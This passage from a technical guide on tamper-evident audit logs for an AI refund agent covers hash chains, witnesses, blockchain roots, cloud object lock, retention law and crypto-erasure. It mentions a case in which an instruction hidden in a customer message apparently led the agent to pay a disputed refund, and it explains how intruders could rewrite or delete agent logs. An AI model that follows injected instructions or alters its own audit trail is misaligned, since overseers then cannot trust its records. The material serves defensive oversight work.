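A hosted witness can reject an update that conflicts with the last one. Help Net Security reports that the developer of halo-record, the Python recording package, hopes to fund his work by running such a service. A witness should require a consistency proof with every update. If it checked only that the number of records had not fallen, it would accept a rewritten log of the same length.

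Bindschaedler and colleagues put the chained roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Their program on the blockchain stores the root for each numbered batch with the sender's identity and the time. The earliest entry for a batch counts, and a conflicting entry for that batch from the same sender is evidence of misbehaviour. The retailer has to announce beforehand which program and sender identity it uses, because otherwise it could keep two sets of roots and reveal the more convenient one.

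They argue that with a blockchain, two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed on a third party in advance. This advantage is limited, as they partly concede, because the blockchain holds only the root. If the retailer loses record 24 or refuses to hand it over, its opponent can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. The parties therefore still need an agreement about keeping and disclosing the records, and they could name a third-party witness in that agreement.

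Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for purely internal audits. They also accept that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain where the parties have an agreed auditor. The retailer already has contracts with its payment company and the model's supplier. It should name a witness in both contracts and have the witness publish the roots so that customers can check them too. A blockchain makes more sense when agents deal directly with each other and their companies have no contract.

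### Testing the layers

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of their recorder, starting with plain JSON and adding one layer at a time: structured records, a hash chain, Merkle trees for batches of 100, and roots on a blockchain. They generated a log of 10,000 synthetic events and tried each kind of alteration at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end.

| Alteration | Plain JSON or structured records | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain roots |
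|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions tested, or 90 per cent. It missed the change to the final record because no later record existed to expose it. If the researchers had picked positions at random from the 10,000 records, the chain would have caught 99.99 per cent of changes. But an intruder trying to hide something he has just done is likely to care most about the latest records. The Merkle trees detected the change to the final record because the recorder had already stored that record's hash when it completed the batch.

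These results apply to a forger who edits records without rewriting the later ones. If he had rewritten them after each edit, the hash chain alone would have detected nothing. The trees would also miss the change if he could replace the stored hashes as well, and only a root he could not alter would then reveal it.

For the fork test, the researchers recorded one version and stored its roots on the blockchain, then recorded a second version separately and compared its roots with the stored ones. The roots differed in all ten forks. A witness holding the same roots would have detected the same mismatches, so the blockchain was not essential. The researchers did not test a witness, a timestamping authority or any other alternative.

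None of the versions raised a false alarm, but live systems will raise some. Bernstein lists innocent reasons for a failed check, such as an operator changing the key without first closing the old chain. The guide advises the operator to save a read-only copy of the log and compare the suspect lines with the copy in the SIEM. It advises against recalculating the codes to clear the error, because that destroys the evidence. For the same reason, the program normally does not compute a new Merkle root over a chain that is already broken.

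### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a median of 47.6 microseconds per event for the full system and 20.3 for plain JSON logging, so the protection added about 27 microseconds. The paper's abstract says that the full system "adds" about 48, which is close to the system's total time. Even at 48 microseconds per event, the retailer's 60,000 records would need less than three seconds of extra computing a day.

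The median does not reflect a slower step at the end of each 100-record batch, when the program builds the tree and signs the message to the blockchain. This step took about 30 milliseconds. In a replay of 38 events from real programming runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

Blockchain fees are a larger expense. The researchers sent 100 roots to a test network, measured the computing work each one required, and multiplied it by assumed prices. With batches of 100 records, they project fees of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Actual fees would vary because prices on both networks fluctuate.

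Smaller batches cost more but shorten the exposed window, the time during which someone who takes over the recorder can still alter a record because its root has not yet left the company. At the projected prices and a steady flow of records, the retailer's choices would be:

| Records per batch | Exposed window | Cheaper network, per day | Ethereum, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 seconds | $13.77 | $41,310 |
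| 100 | 2.4 minutes | $1.38 | $4,131 |
| 1,000 | 24 minutes | $0.14 | $413 |

With batches of 100, the retailer would pay about $500 a year on the cheaper network. The window grows when business is slow, because batches take longer to fill. The recorder should therefore also close a batch after a fixed time, say two minutes. The window also grows if the network is unavailable or the retailer deliberately withholds a root. Someone outside the retailer has to check that roots keep arriving, because otherwise the retailer could extend the window indefinitely.

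### Draft formats for agent logs

Several people have proposed a common format for tamper-evident agent logs through the IETF. As of early October 2026, the proposals described here are all still drafts, each valid for at most six months.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a single file that contains a hash-chained log, a digital signature and a program that checks them. The second version, dated 4 September 2026, expires on 8 March 2027. The package is convenient for a customer with no special software, but she should run a checking program from another source, because a retailer willing to falsify the log could also supply a program that approves it.

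Some drafts give the log to a party other than the agent. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has a governance platform run the log so that the agent cannot forge its own trail. This protects the retailer against its agent, but it protects a customer only if the retailer does not control the platform. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign each record and register it with an independent evidence custodian, which checks the hash chain and the sequence. This is the closest of the drafts to the witness that the retailer needs, but it also expires soonest, on 15 October 2026. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an individual submission that expires on 24 November, defines a package of records for regulators to inspect.

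Sharif published a new version of his draft on 19 August 2026, valid until 19 February 2027. It requires a hash chain but makes signatures and outside timestamps optional, and recommends the timestamps only for agents at its two highest trust levels. The retailer could therefore follow the draft in full and still rewrite a day's log in three seconds. If the retailer adopts this format, its contracts should require either outside timestamps or that it deposit its roots with a witness.

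## Preventing deletion with object-lock storage

A hash chain can show the investigator that someone changed record 24 of run 187, but it can't restore the record's original limit of 2,000 euros. To recover it, she needs a copy that nobody could overwrite. Object lock provides one through a cloud-storage setting that stops anyone from overwriting or deleting a stored file until a date the customer has chosen.

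### How the lock works in Amazon S3

Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Suppose the retailer's audit store uploads a file every minute containing the event records received since the last upload. Object lock requires versioning, so saving a file under an existing name adds a new version and keeps the old one. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that each lock protects a single version. S3 stores a retain-until date with that version and won't delete or overwrite it before then. The retailer can set the date for each file or give the bucket a default period, counted from each version's creation. With a default of 183 days, S3 would protect the file containing the refund until 17 March 2027.

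Anyone with permission to set retention can move the date later, but the lock's mode determines whether anyone can move it earlier. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the file if their request includes an explicit instruction to bypass the lock. But Amazon's web console adds that instruction automatically for users who have the permission, so they can delete a file there without asking to bypass the lock.

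Compliance mode has no bypass permission. S3 doesn't let anyone shorten a compliance lock or change its mode, including the root user, the identity that owns the AWS account and can normally do anything in it. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire account.

For disputes of unknown length, S3 offers a legal hold, which has no end date and works independently of the retention period. If the customer is still contesting the refund on 17 March, a hold keeps the file locked until someone with the right permission removes it. Once the retention date has passed, removing the hold makes the file deletable immediately. AWS suggests that a company's legal team manage the holds while its IT team runs the storage. In September, AWS added an alternative called an event hold (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). It has a set duration,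 such as one year, which S3 starts counting only when someone releases the hold. The retailer could release it when the dispute ends and keep the records locked for another year in case the customer appeals.

Locks and holds apply to files, so the retailer cannot hold record 24 alone. Run 187 began at 02:13:41 and lasted 31 seconds, so its 30 records are in two one-minute files, which also contain about 50 records from other runs. The customer's message and the order data are in a separate content store and also need a hold.

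A delete request can appear to succeed on a locked file. If the request names the version, S3 rejects it with a 403 error. If it gives only the file's name, S3 returns "200 OK" and places a delete marker on top of the locked version, which hides the file from ordinary listings but doesn't remove it from storage. Other storage products that copy Amazon's interface behave the same way, and Dell has a support article about it titled *ECS objects under object lock retention still can be deleted*.

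### Where Azure and Google differ

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have the same basic arrangement, with a weaker setting for trials and a stronger one that nobody can reverse. Microsoft calls these unlocked and locked retention policies. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a single retention period for a whole bucket, and its *Object Retention Lock* describes a retention period for each file. The providers differ in the following ways.

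| | Amazon S3 | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files stored before the policy | The bucket's default period does not cover them | A policy on the container covers them | A policy on the bucket covers them |
| Adding to a locked file | Only as a new version | Possible with append blobs, a file type for logs | Only as a new version |
| Deleting the account or project | Deletes locked files | Fails while a locked container holds files | Fails until someone removes a block called a lien |

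Append blobs suit logging. According to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, a program can keep adding blocks to the end of an append blob, but nobody can change or delete the earlier blocks. The retention period runs from the last addition, so if the retailer added to one file for ten days under a 90-day policy, Azure would protect the file for 100 days from its creation.

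Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself about unlocked policies, the weaker setting. Its overview of immutable storage says that both locked and unlocked policies prevent deletion, but its page on container-level policies says that unlocked ones do not. The retailer should assume that an unlocked policy gives no protection. Microsoft recommends locking a policy within about 24 hours of setting it up. Once the policy is locked, the retailer can lengthen a container's retention period only five times, so it should not plan on repeatedly extending a short one.

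Google's lien protects the project only from people who lack permission to remove the lien, and the project's owner has that permission. But Google Cloud won't let a customer destroy an encryption key while a locked file still depends on it. AWS doesn't prevent this, according to its *Object Lock considerations*.

### Setting up the log account

In August 2025, Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) described a criminal group that steals a victim's cloud data and then destroys the originals and the backups. According to Wiz's *Storm-0501 deploys cloud-based ransomware*, the group made itself owner of all the victim's Azure subscriptions and removed the immutability settings on stored files. Those policies were presumably unlocked, since Azure does not let anyone delete a locked one. An intruder with that much power over the retailer's main account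 should find no way from there into the logs. On AWS, the retailer could set up its storage in this order:

1. Open a separate account for logs. Akamai's *Protect logs in Object Storage* recommends using it for nothing else and admitting only security administrators. In that account, create a bucket with object lock. AWS does not allow anyone to turn the lock or versioning off afterwards.
2. Give the audit store a credential that can add files but cannot delete them, set retention or bypass a lock. The permission to set retention matters because a period attached to an individual file overrides the bucket's default, so a stolen credential could otherwise upload files with a one-day lock. Investigators get separate read-only credentials. Akamai advises replacing all of these every 90 days, and waiting for the new one to take effect before revoking the old.
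3. Set the default retention period, so that every new file has a lock from the moment S3 stores it.
4. Keep the encryption keys under different administrators from the bucket, so that nobody who manages the logs can also make them unreadable.
5. Copy every file to a second locked bucket. As AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enabling S3 Object Lock on existing buckets* (2023) notes, the copy can be in another account or another region. S3 copies the locks along with the files.
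6. Run the system in governance mode for a few days with test data. Mistakes in the period or the file names are easy to undo at this stage.
7. Switch the default to compliance mode and try to delete a new file. The attempt must fail.

The command for the last switch, with an invented bucket name, would be:

```
aws s3api put-object-lock-configuration \
  --bucket refund-agent-audit \
  --object-lock-configuration '{"ObjectLockEnabled": "Enabled",
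    "Rule": {"DefaultRetention": {"Mode": "COMPLIANCE", "Days": 183}}}'
```

The new default applies only to files that arrive after the change. Files from the trial stay in governance mode, which is a good reason to use test data for the trial.

The test deletion is easy to get wrong. A request without a version number returns "200 OK" whether or not the lock works. A request from the audit store's own credential fails even without a lock, because that credential has no permission to delete, and it returns the same 403 error as a working lock. The tester should use an identity with full rights to delete, name the exact version, and check afterwards that the version is still there. She should also try to shorten the retention period. Ideally, the test uses a file uploaded for the purpose with a one-day lock, in case the lock works but the period is wrong.

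### The time before the lock

The lock begins only when S3 receives the file. Until then, the records are on a machine where someone with sufficient access can change them. The refund went out at 02:14:07, so record 24 would remain unlocked for 45 minutes and 53 seconds if the audit store uploaded its records every hour on the hour, or for 53 seconds if it uploaded them at the start of every minute.

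| | Hourly uploads | One-minute uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for a lock | 60 minutes | 1 minute |
| Average wait | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Unlocked records just before an upload | 2,500 | 42 |

An intruder who takes over the audit store just before three o'clock could delete the customer's message from the hour's records, change the limit and the amount, or discard the whole file. After editing the records, he could recompute the hash chain for all 2,500 of them in 0.12 seconds, and S3 would then lock the false version for six months.

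If the retailer sends a root to an outside witness after every 100 records, the root that covers record 24 will have left the company by about 02:17. After the intruder's edit at 02:55, the file would no longer match that root, so the retailer would learn that somebody had tampered with it. With hourly uploads, however, the true record would be gone, whereas one-minute uploads would have put it out of the intruder's reach at 02:15. The retailer therefore has little reason to wait an hour between uploads, although more uploads mean more request charges.

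This window can be eliminated for payments. The harness already waits for the audit store to confirm the log entry for an intended payment before it sends any money. If the audit store uploads that entry as a separate file and confirms it only after S3 has accepted the file, the entry is locked before the harness sends the payment. At roughly 1,200 refunds a day, this adds about as many uploads as the one-minute schedule requires.

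The second copy takes longer. AWS sells an option for faster copying and expects it to copy most files within seconds and 99.99 per cent within 15 minutes. At 1,440 uploads a day, about one file a week would take longer than 15 minutes, so an alert on late copies should allow for an occasional slow one.

### What the lock leaves open

Object lock protects the data it receives, whether or not that data is accurate. AWS requires a checksum, a short value computed from the file, with every upload to a bucket that sets retention, but the checksum only confirms that the file did not change in transit. If a faulty harness records a payment of 1,900 euros as 190, or an intruder who controls the recorder enters a false figure, S3 will preserve the error.

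Someone who can add files but not delete them can still hide a record. An insider with the audit store's credential could upload a doctored file under the same name as the one that contains record 24. S3 would keep both versions but return the newer one to an investigator who requested the file by name. S3 also does not lock delete markers, so an administrator could add one to hide the file before an auditor's visit and remove it afterwards. The investigator should always list every version and every marker. Each log file should have exactly one version, so a second version or any marker needs explaining. CloudTrail can help identify who created it if the retailer has turned on logging for individual files.

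Destroying the encryption key has much the same effect as deleting the files. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Storm-0501 intruders encrypted the files they could not delete and then deleted the keys. Wiz adds that Azure's key store limited the damage because it keeps deleted keys recoverable for a time. On AWS, a locked file whose key is gone stays in the bucket, unreadable, until its retention date passes. A retailer that doesn't need its own keys can avoid the problem by using S3's default encryption.

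Whoever controls the log account can close it, and on AWS that deletes even files in compliance mode. Unpaid bills are another risk, since Microsoft warns that if an account holder stops paying, the ordinary terms of the contract decide what happens to locked data. A copy in a second account with different administrators protects against a rogue employee, but it doesn't protect the customer against the retailer, which can close both accounts. If the records have to survive even when the retailer wants them deleted, someone else must hold a full copy.

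The retention period can also be too short. With a period of 30 days, anyone with permission to delete could remove the refund's records from 15 October onward, possibly before the customer's bank had raised a dispute. If the retailer notices in time, it can extend the locks, but it has to extend each existing version's lock because a new default would cover only files stored later.

A retention period that is too long is worse in compliance mode, because nobody can shorten it. If someone types 60 years instead of 6, keeping each year's logs for the extra 54 years would cost about $6,500 in S3's standard tier, at about $120 a year. The greater problem is that those files contain customers' names and complaints, which the retailer may have a legal duty to erase. AWS allows locks of up to 100 years, but the retailer can set a lower limit in the bucket's access policy. AWS checks that limit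 only when a request arrives, so it doesn't stop an active event hold from moving the retain-until date forward. The retailer should therefore also restrict who may set event holds and who may change the bucket's default.

### What it costs

The refund agent produces about 1.2 GB of text a day. If the retailer deletes each file when its retention period ends, the store levels off at about 220 GB with a six-month period and 2,630 GB with a six-year one. In September 2026, AWS's list price in its eastern US region was $0.023 per GB a month for S3 Standard. For Glacier Deep Archive, the cheapest tier, Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* gives $0.00099 per GB a month.

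| Period | Size of the full store | S3 Standard, per month | Deep Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 220 GB | $5.06 | $0.22 |
| Six years | 2,630 GB | $60.49 | $2.60 |

The six-year store would be half full on average while it fills, so the first six years would cost about $2,180 in the standard tier or $94 in the archive tier. A second copy would double these costs. AWS charges separately for requests, retrieval and moves between tiers. The lock itself is unlikely to add much. Microsoft, for example, charges nothing extra for the capacity locked data uses.

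To read a file in Deep Archive, an investigator has to request a restore and wait, probably for hours. AWS also charges for at least 180 days of storage, even if the customer deletes the file sooner. With a six-month retention period, the archive would save less than $5 a month, too little to justify delaying an urgent investigation. With a six-year period, the retailer could keep the latest six months in the standard tier and move older files to the archive, for about $7.45 a month in total. The files keep their locks when they move. The small event records can stay in the standard tier, since six years of them come to 67 GB and cost about $1.55 a month. The investigator could then find the right record immediately and wait only for the text that goes with it.

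Standard-IA is a middle tier for files that people seldom read but need quickly. It costs $0.0125 per GB a month, plus $0.01 for each GB read. Customers used to have to wait 30 days before moving files there, but AWS ended that restriction in July (*Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA*, 2026). For the retailer, Standard-IA would cut the six-year bill to about $33 a month without delaying reads.

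### When a log needs both a lock and a hash chain

AWS recommends compliance mode for agents' most important logs. It says such storage supports "tamper-evident audit trails" but treats cryptographic integrity as a separate practice. Treating the two separately is more accurate than calling the storage tamper-evident, because a lock preserves the original but doesn't authenticate a copy.

A customer's lawyer who receives record 24 by email could ask for read access to the bucket and check in S3 when the file arrived and how long its lock lasts. But the retailer might have prepared two buckets with different histories and shown her the one that suited it. She would still need a root that a witness received in September to rule that out.

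The chain is of little use without the records, which the object lock preserves. If a log file has a hidden version as well as a visible one, their upload times show which came first, and the chain shows which one matches the root.

Locked storage alone may be enough if the retailer only wants its logs to survive an intruder or a careless administrator. For an internal audit, the retailer should add a hash chain, which also exposes clumsy edits made before the upload. The refund agent's records may end up in a dispute with an outsider, so they need a lock, a hash chain and a witness who holds the roots.

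## How long to keep records and how to erase personal data

The retailer has to choose a retention period before it locks its files, and in compliance mode nobody can shorten that period afterwards. Several laws set a minimum period for certain records. But much of what the refund agent stores is about customers, and privacy law lets them ask the retailer to erase it.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

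The AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Most of these serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging job applicants or a person's creditworthiness. Others are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that pays a retailer's refunds is probably in neither group. If the retailer also let it decide which customers may buy on credit, it would become high-risk. Under Article 25, the retailer would then count as the system's provider, the party responsible for its design, even if another company had built it. A company that only uses a system as intended is a deployer and has fewer duties.

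*Article 12*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, or to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

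Two later articles of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set the retention periods. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both apply only to logs under the company's own control, so if a supplier hosts the model and the retailer runs the harness, each keeps its own logs. Neither article obliges either company to obtain the other's logs, though an investigator may need both. A regulator can demand access to the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

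Six months is short compared with the Act's other periods. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems directly, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have to answer an accusation without them. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep all the data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, which would override an ordinary deletion schedule.

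None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs that Article 12 describes, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

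### What Article 12 does not demand

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures, locked storage or witnesses, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe a blockchain or cryptographic tamper evidence. A text file that any administrator can edit would seem to satisfy its wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might extend that requirement to the logs, but it still would not stop the operator from rewriting its own records.

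The article also leaves open which events count as relevant. Ojewale and colleagues read it as requiring logs that let regulators verify whether a system stayed within its intended purpose and met its legal obligations, which goes further than the text. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough wherever people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The refund case supports this in practice, because the missing approval matters as much as the payment. It is much less certain that the law requires companies to record approvals.

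Technical standards should eventually settle some of this. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging, for use with a risk management system. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging as the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment, so neither was finished.

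iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The European edition of the international standard is due two weeks later, on 14 June, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. To speed up its AI standards, the European standards organisations decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. The first published version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported, and a company that builds its log around it should expect a revision.

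A company that follows a published standard is presumed to conform to the Act only once the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal. Companies may comply by other means, but they then have to show that those means are adequate.

### Rules for brokers and card payments

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep ledgers and similar core records for six years and business communications for three. Both kinds of record must be easily accessible for the first two years. If a broker's AI agent writes to clients about their trades, its messages are likely to count as business communications.

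Paragraph (f) gives the firm two ways to protect electronic records. It can use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, which was the only option until the SEC amended the rule in 2022. Or it can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of each record, showing every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also allow the firm to re-create the original record.

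A hash chain alone cannot meet that last condition because it cannot restore an edited record. A firm that chooses the audit trail therefore has to save every earlier version, and someone has to protect those versions from the firm's own administrators. Locked storage is the simpler choice for agent logs, since nobody has a good reason to edit them.

The PCI Security Standards Council's data security standard, which may apply to the retailer, requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for at least twelve months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. It also forbids them to store a card's three-digit security code after the payment has been authorised, even in encrypted form. A customer might type that code into a refund chat without being asked, and it could then end up in the logs.

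| Rule | Who must keep records | Which records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk AI | Technical documentation | Ten years from market launch |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Core records; communications | Six years; three years |
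| PCI card standard | Companies that handle card data | Audit logs | Twelve months |

### The duty to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets no fixed retention period. Under its principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The retailer therefore needs a reason to keep each type of record, and the possibility that logs might be useful some day is a weak reason. A related principle, data minimisation, limits what the retailer may collect.

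Article 17 of the GDPR adds a right to erasure. A customer can invoke it on several grounds, including that the company no longer needs the data, that she has withdrawn the consent the company relied on, or that the company has handled the data unlawfully. The company must act without undue delay and report back to her within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

Two of the exceptions to the right to erasure matter for audit trails. A company may keep data that EU or member-state law requires it to keep, and data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The first exception does not cover the laws of other countries, so a US broker with customers in Europe could not use it to justify keeping records for six years under the SEC's rule, and would need some other ground.

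Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data-protection law, and Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR largely unaffected. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations applies to logs that the Act requires. The most workable reading is that the company must keep the required logs for at least six months but may not include personal data that the logs' purpose doesn't require.

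### A refund chat locked until 2032

Suppose the retailer had chosen six years for its compliance-mode lock. On 15 September 2026 a customer asks for a 40-euro refund on a support belt and mentions that she bought it after an operation. The agent pays the refund, and nobody complains. On 1 February 2027 she asks the retailer to erase the chat, which is locked until September 2032. The retailer has to answer by 1 March.

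The retailer can probably keep the payment's date, amount and reference, because tax and accounting law requires businesses to document such transactions. It has no comparable reason to keep the remark about the operation. That remark is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply, because the refund agent isn't high-risk. If it did apply, it would justify keeping the required logs only until the middle of March.

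The exception for legal claims applies to this customer but not to the one in run 187. He received 1,900 euros, the retailer may want the money back, and his message may explain why the agent paid. The retailer can refuse to erase the message while that dispute is open. The woman with the support belt could also sue one day, but so could every customer, and if the exception covered them all, none would have a right to erasure.

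National law can change how long a record must be kept. Germany's commercial code requires merchants to keep the business letters they receive for six years, counted from the end of the calendar year. If a refund message counts as a business letter, a German retailer must keep it until 31 December 2032, and the lock ends more than three months too early. The retailer should therefore find out which laws apply to each type of record before it adopts a round retention period from another industry.

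Elsewhere, the retailer may have a legal duty to erase a file that nobody can delete. Article 17 makes no exception for companies that have made deletion impossible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, takes the same view in its draft Guidelines 02/2025 on blockchains, which state that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach. Blockchains raise the same problem as locked files. On AWS, the only way left to remove the chat would be to close the log account, which would also destroy everyone else's records. The retailer therefore has to put a solution in place before it locks the first file.

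### Removing personal data before writing

The most direct approach is redaction, or removing personal details before storing a record. A program can reliably find card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers because they follow fixed patterns. Redaction is the only lawful approach for a security code, since the retailer may not store the code at all.

Free text is harder to redact because a pattern can't detect that "since my operation" is health data, or that "my neighbour Jonas took the parcel" names a second person. A language model can detect more of these details but still misses some. Suppose each chat contains three personal details and the redactor catches 99 per cent of them. With 2,000 chats a day, 60 details reach the locked store each day, or 21,900 a year, and nobody can remove them afterwards.

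Redaction can also remove evidence. If the message in run 187 hid an instruction inside something that looked like an address, the redactor might delete the one sentence the investigator needs, and nobody could tell because no other copy exists.

If the retailer stores the redacted text with a hash of the original, so that it can check a copy the customer later produces, the hash makes it easy to recover a missing detail. A five-digit postcode has only 100,000 possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all in less than a second by filling the gap and hashing the result. The hash must therefore include a secret value that the guesser doesn't have.

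Redaction is worth doing for data the retailer must never store and for details that no investigation would need. For the rest of the chat, the retailer needs a way to keep the text now and remove it later.

### Keeping the text apart from its hash

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the text separately, so the hash chain and the Merkle trees cover only the small event records. If the retailer deletes the customer's chat, no hash in the chain changes and every check still passes.

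This mostly works for the woman's request. The record still shows that the agent received a message at a certain time and refunded 40 euros, but the remark about her operation is gone. The retailer can also no longer show what she wrote, which is what the erasure is meant to achieve.

However, the separate store must permit deletion, so an intruder with the right permissions could delete the message that carried his instruction, which object lock was meant to prevent. A short lock reduces this danger but conflicts with the deadline for erasure. If every text is locked for six months and a customer asks for erasure on the tenth day, the retailer has to wait almost six months to comply, but the GDPR allows one month.

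The remaining record may still be personal data, because it contains the order number, which the retailer's order system connects to a name. As long as tax law requires the retailer to keep the order, the retailer can probably justify keeping a record that refers to it. The retailer should also check the other fields, because a tool's arguments can include a delivery address or a phrase copied from the chat.

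### Destroying the key

Encryption lets the retailer erase a customer's data while the file holding it is still locked. The retailer encrypts each text before storing it and keeps the key elsewhere. When a customer asks for erasure, the retailer destroys the key. The locked file remains until 2032, but nobody can read it or any of its backup copies.

This works only if nobody can produce the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a two-level scheme in which all the keys come from one master secret:

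K_t = HKDF(master, t)

k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, i)

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function. K_t is the key for batch t, and k_(t,i) encrypts the text of event i in that batch. The scheme is designed for disclosure, so an auditor examining three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others from them. If a court forces the retailer to hand over K_t, though, the recipient can derive every key in the batch.

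Suppose the retailer uses this scheme to erase the customer's chat and deletes k_(t,i). It can easily recompute the key, because it still has K_t, the event's identifier is in the log, and HKDF always gives the same output for the same input. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure requires destroying or re-wrapping the batch's key material, and that deleting the event's own key is not enough. Re-wrapping means protecting the keys that should survive with a new key before destroying the old one.

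Their formulas also imply that anyone who still has the master secret can recompute K_t. To erase one chat for good, the retailer would have to destroy the master secret as well, and would then lose access to every other text, about 131 million of them after six years at 60,000 records a day. It could re-encrypt all the others first, but doing that for each request would hardly be practical.

The retailer should therefore generate a random key for each run instead of deriving it. One key per run works better for erasure than one per event, because the harness sends the conversation with every model call, so the customer's words appear in several records. The standing instructions contain no customer data and can stay under a shared key. The retailer keeps the run keys in a table outside the locked storage, encrypted with a master key. Once it deletes a run's key from the table and its backups,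 the master key can't recreate it, because the run key was random.

With one 32-byte key per run and 2,000 runs a day, six years of keys take up about 140 MB. If each run instead had its own managed key in a cloud key service, the keys would cost more than four million dollars a month by the end of the sixth year, based on the AWS price of about a dollar a month per key.

The table needs backups because losing it would make every chat unreadable. A deleted key survives in the backups until they expire. If the retailer keeps them for 14 days, the erasure takes full effect within the GDPR's one-month deadline. Some key services also let customers recover a deleted key for a limited time. This protects against intruders who destroy keys, but it delays a lawful erasure by the length of the recovery period.

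An insider could destroy evidence by deleting keys from the table. Deleting the key for run 187 would make the customer's message unreadable, although the record of the payment and the 2,000-euro limit would remain. The retailer should require two people to approve each deletion, and should write an event record with the run, the reason, the approvers and the time. The investigator can then distinguish an erasure at a customer's request from an attempt to hide something. The event record should refer to the request by number so that it doesn't repeat the name the retailer has just erased.

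The retailer can use the same table to enforce the ordinary retention period. If it decides to keep chats for twelve months, a nightly job deletes the keys of older runs without customers having to ask, but keeps those for runs with an open dispute.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone can link the remaining metadata to a person. Destroying the key also leaves the encrypted file in place, and a future attack might break the cipher. This risk is small for a file that is encrypted with a strong modern cipher and kept for six years, but it would be much greater for one that stays on a public blockchain indefinitely.

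### When a hash is still personal data

After the key is deleted, the log still contains the hash of the customer's message. That hash is personal data only if someone can reasonably connect it to her.

European regulators have long been sceptical of plain hashes. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, classed hashing as pseudonymisation in its Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques. Pseudonymised data do not directly identify a person, but someone with additional information can restore the identity, so the data usually remain personal data. The Working Party was concerned that anyone can recover a short, predictable value, such as a customer number, from its hash by guessing. The EDPB takes a similar view in its draft guidelines on blockchains.

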